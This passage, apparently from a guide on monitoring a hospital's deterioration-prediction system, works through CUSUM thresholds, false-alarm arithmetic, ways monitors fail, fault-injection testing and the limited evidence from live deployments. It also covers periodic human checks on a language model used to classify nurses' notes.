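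To get one false alarm a year across all 50 signals, the hospital must run each test at a level of 1/(50 × 365), or about 0.0055%. For a normally distributed signal, this raises the threshold from 2.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 1% level, to 3.9. Small changes become much harder to detect: if the daily average rises by one standard deviation, the stricter test takes about 480 days to raise an alarm, compared with 11 days at the 1% level.

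### Adding up small departures

A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, recovers most of this lost time. It is the running sum that Klymenko's software keeps of its forecast errors, applied here to daily values:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

Here zₜ is the day's value, in standard deviations above the reference average. Starting from 0, four days at 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.1 bring the sum to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.2. None of these values is unusual on its own, but a long run of such days will bring the sum to its threshold. In normal times, subtracting 0.5 each day pulls the sum back towards zero.

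With Klymenko's threshold of 8, each signal raises a false alarm about once every 52 years by a standard approximation, so 50 signals together raise roughly one a year. The table gives the average time to an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed daily values.

| Rise in the daily value | Daily test at 1% | Daily test at 0.0055% | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 30 days | 2,600 days | 84 days |
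| 1 | 11 days | 480 days | 16 days |
| 2 | 3 days | 32 days | 6 days |
| 3 | 1 day | 5 days | 4 days |
| 5 | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
| False alarms a year, 50 signals | 180 | 1 | 1 |

The single-day test is faster only for very large changes, so the hospital could run one with a threshold of, say, five standard deviations alongside the CUSUM. To detect falls as well as rises, the hospital would need a second sum, and the thresholds for both sums would have to increase to about 8.7 to keep the same number of false alarms.

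A higher threshold delays detection only slightly. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) states the usual result that the delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 makes false alarms 2.7 times rarer and delays the detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by only two days.

The assumption that days are independent doesn't hold on real wards, because busy influenza days tend to come in runs. These runs push the sum up and cause extra false alarms, so the hospital should check the threshold on its own recorded data.

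The outcome monitor needs a version for yes-or-no results. Among the low-oxygen patients in the virus example, risk rose from 4% to 16%. Each deterioration adds ln(0.16/0.04), or 1.39, to a running sum, and each patient who stays well subtracts ln(0.96/0.84), or 0.13. With an alarm threshold of 7, the average time between false alarms is at least e⁷, or about 1,100 such patients, which is more than three years at the hospital's rate of about six a week. These false alarms are in addition to the one a year from monitoring the inputs. After the virus arrives, the sum reaches 7 after about 60 patients, or ten weeks.

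### Grouping and repeating tests

The hospital can also reduce the number of tests by averaging each input over the five wards. This turns 40 ward signals into eight, which with the ten hospital-wide figures makes 18 tests a day. With one false alarm allowed a year, each test can then use a significance level of about 0.015%.

Whether grouping helps depends on how many wards change. If influenza raises breathing rates by one standard deviation on all five wards, the grouped daily test raises an alarm after about 12 days, whereas five separate tests would take about 97. If only one ward changes, the other four dilute the signal, and the average delay is about 1,300 days with grouping, compared with about 480 for separate tests. Grouping therefore suits causes that affect every ward, such as a season or a shared laboratory, but makes a new transplant ward harder to detect.

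When a test takes little effort to repeat, repeating it after a failure removes most false alarms. If single paired blood-pressure readings differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of ten has a standard deviation of about 2.5. A correct cuff will then fail the 8-point limit about once in 640 checks, so checking 50 cuffs monthly will produce about one false alarm a year. If the technician takes ten more readings before withdrawing a cuff, a correct cuff among the 50 will fail both checks only once in several hundred years. A cuff that reads 15 points too high will still fail both more than 99% of the time.

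### How the monitors themselves fail

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor with nothing to detect. Each monitor should therefore record daily that it ran and how many cases it read.

Some failures leave even that record looking normal. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a set of checks for unequal performance between patient groups, using synthetic records for 16 diseases. One check diagnoses how a difference arises, relying on a list of the columns through which it might enter. The check classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When the list was wrong, it recovered none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output revealed the failure.

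A monitor can miss a fault if its reference data include an earlier occurrence of the same fault. In a normal month, 8% of the hospital's scores reach 0.15, and the daily share has a standard deviation of one percentage point, so a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 11%. If the reference year includes a 30-day laboratory fault that raised the share to 14%, the average becomes 8.5% and the standard deviation 1.9 points. The threshold rises to 14.3%, and a repeat of the fault would usually stay below it. The hospital should remove known incidents from the reference data and compare the remaining months with one another before accepting them.

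Too little reference data can make false alarms more frequent. With 30 days of data, the estimated average is typically wrong by about 0.18 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, the CUSUM with a threshold of 8 gives a false alarm every 4.5 years instead of every 52. With a year of data, a typical underestimate still shortens the interval to about 25 years. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) describes a simulation that measures this effect. The simulation repeatedly estimates the reference model from a simulated dataset, sets the threshold as if that model were exact, and counts the false alarms on data from the true model. A hospital could use the same procedure to decide how many months of reference data to collect.

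Reference data also go out of date, but refreshing them often can hide gradual drift. Suppose the oxygen probes wear so that they read 0.2 points higher each month, and the hospital compares each month with the one before. No comparison comes near a one-point threshold, but after 15 months the probes read three points too high. The hospital can catch this drift by keeping one approved reference period permanently and comparing every new reference with it. A named person should approve each replacement and record the reason. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that evidence for one configuration may not hold after a material change. New equipment or a new model should therefore prompt an immediate review of the reference.

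Even a correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. According to the survey, human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to step in. The hospital can limit false alarms, as described above, and combine alarms that share a cause. If the laboratory interface stops, for example, the engineer should get one message rather than one for every affected signal. An unanswered alarm should pass to a second person after a fixed time. The hospital can also send occasional test alarms and time the response.

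A monitor may share a weakness with the component it checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power among the things redundant components can share. Roy and colleagues cite oxygen probes that missed dangerously low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A second probe of the same type would probably make the same error, whereas a laboratory measurement of arterial blood would reveal it. A second model trained on the hospital's own records could likewise repeat the first model's mistakes about young patients. For each monitor, the hospital should list the instruments, data feeds, software and training data it relies on. Each item listed then needs at least one monitor that does not depend on it.

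The last case is a language model used as a judge. The hospital might use one to read the notes in which nurses explain why they dismissed a page, and to flag those that suggest a changed requirement. The judge is a learned component, so all seven sources apply to it. For example, its supplier may update it, or nurses may start to use abbreviations it misreads. The hospital can rerun the judge on a fixed set of notes that people have already classified, which would reveal an update. The hospital also needs people to read a fresh sample of notes every month, including some the judge did not flag. If 3% of the unflagged notes should have been flagged, a random sample of 100 unflagged notes has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

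### Testing with deliberate faults

The hospital can test the whole design on recorded data before relying on it. It runs the monitors on a year of records that it did not use to set the thresholds, first with the records unchanged and then with one artificial fault at a time.

| Source | Change to the recording | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Add 15 points to one cuff's readings, but not to the calibrated cuff's | The paired readings differ |
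| Data-path fault | Repeat a day's laboratory results with new time stamps, for real and fictitious patients | The fictitious patient's values are wrong |
| Input shift | Add transplant patients from another hospital's records | Only that ward's input signals change at first |
| Concept shift | Change the outcome to "deteriorated" for one in eight low-oxygen patients who stayed well | The outcome monitor raises an alarm |
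| Model error | Halve all scores for patients under 30, in the reference period as well | The review by age group finds too many misses |
| Changed component | Subtract 0.02 from every score after a chosen night | The nightly rerun fails |
| Changed requirement | Leave the data alone and deliver a mock notice that redefines deterioration | The owner revises the record, and the data monitors stay silent |

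The model error must also be present in the reference period. If it appeared only halfway through the recording, the test would show whether the monitors detect a change in the component, rather than an error that was there from the start. The test of the changed requirement covers people as well as software. The mock notice should arrive in the same inbox as real ones, and the test should measure how long the owner takes to read it, rewrite the rule and have old cases rescored. The hospital should run this test on a copy of the system so that the mock rule can't affect patients.

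Each fault needs to be tested at several sizes and with many starting dates. Blakely scales artificial disturbances to each instrument's normal working range and uses four levels of severity, from changes that resemble ordinary variation to unrestricted changes. The middle levels are probably the most useful for a hospital, because a simple range check already catches impossible values.

The results should include at least four figures for each source:

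- the share of faults detected within the acceptable delay;
- the time from the fault to the alarm;
- the number of false alarms in the unchanged recording;
- the share of alarms attributed to the right source.

The average detection delay can mislead when reported alone. A monitor that catches only the ten most obvious of 50 faults, each within a day, has a shorter average delay than one that catches 45 within five days. Cerqueira and colleagues define a delay measure that leaves out missed changes, and they warn that it must always be reported with the share of changes detected. They also count several alarms about one change as a single detection, so repeated alarms don't improve a monitor's score.

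A test comparing monitors should vary one part of the monitor at a time and hold the rest constant. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) compares rules for choosing which cases to label. It feeds the labels from each rule into the same CUSUM, so that differences in delay come from the choice of cases. It also reports how many runs ended without an alarm.

A small test supports only modest claims. If the monitors detect all 50 injected faults, the true detection rate could still be as low as 94%, at 95% confidence. The false alarm rate takes longer to measure. After a year without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, at the same confidence. Showing that it is at most one a year takes about three years without a false alarm.

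The thresholds must also work on data that weren't used to set them. Cerqueira and colleagues tune each detector on all their datasets except one, then test it on that one. The hospital could do the same with its wards. Roy and colleagues found that their CUSUM's false alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which simulated patients it received than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one cohort did not transfer to another.

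### Why injected faults flatter the design

The people who design monitors usually also choose the faults used to test them, and they tend to choose faults the monitors can detect. Artificial faults are also tidier than real ones, because they often begin at a definite moment, come one at a time and affect every case in the same way. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that each of their trials contains a single change and that every label arrives immediately.

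The outcomes in a recording also stay the same when the scores change. In a real hospital, lower scores lead to fewer pages, fewer early treatments and more deteriorations. Nurses there would stop using a cuff if they noticed it was giving wrong readings, which could help patients but also remove the evidence from the data.

Blakely's experiment shows that detection depends on the background data as well as the faults. Blakely added the same kinds of simulated cyber attack to recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the second level of severity, classical statistical methods detected 100% of cases for six of the seven disturbances on the simulator. On the real facility, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the method and the disturbance, and neural networks did worst. The 11 detectors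 ranked similarly on both, so a simulation may help a team choose a detector, but the team can't use it to predict how often that detector will work. An earlier comparison of thirty methods by Hartung and colleagues, which Blakely cites, found the same gap between simulated and real data for ordinary process faults.

Both of Blakely's test sites were industrial plants in steady operation, so the gap may be larger or smaller in a hospital. To narrow the gap, the hospital can ask someone outside the design team to choose the faults and keep them secret. It can copy faults from its incident log, introduce some of them gradually, and combine them, for example by adding a failed interface to an influenza season. Then it can run the monitors on live data for some months while staff review the alarms without acting on them automatically.

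### How little evidence comes from live systems

Few published studies test monitors in live use. In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that 78 present a monitoring approach or tool and the other 16 report practitioners' experience.

| Evidence for the approach or tool | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Test on a public dataset | 11 |
| Test on an internal dataset | 11 |
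| Controlled study with users | 2 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

These figures partly reflect how the reviewers chose their sources. They looked for monitoring in real use and excluded methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulations. Tool websites, which rarely contain formal evaluations, make up 39 of the 94 sources. Companies may also have tested their monitors without publishing the results. But a hospital buying a monitor has to rely on public information, which for most of these products is a description of features.

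The review divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, multi-step work by AI agents, the servers, and the application in which people use the results. Most monitoring concentrates on the predictions. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Five is a slightly unfair standard for conventional systems, because only systems built on generative models have an agent layer. Still, the limited coverage is consistent with the difficulty of finding causes, since a monitor on one layer can't show that a fault began in another. Only two sources, including Pham and colleagues' CDSeer, monitor concept drift.

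The evidence is weakest for generative systems. Of the 50 sources that cover them, 46 come from outside academic publishing and 33 are tool websites. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its tool, and another reports monitoring over 10 billion model outputs. Neither figure measures how many faults the tools detected or missed. Many of these tools use language models as judges. Naveed and colleagues find little evidence on how well such judges agree with users and experts, or whether they stay reliable as conditions change.

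Existing evaluations mostly measure detection accuracy, speed and data quality. Few measure whether the people who received the alarms made better decisions.
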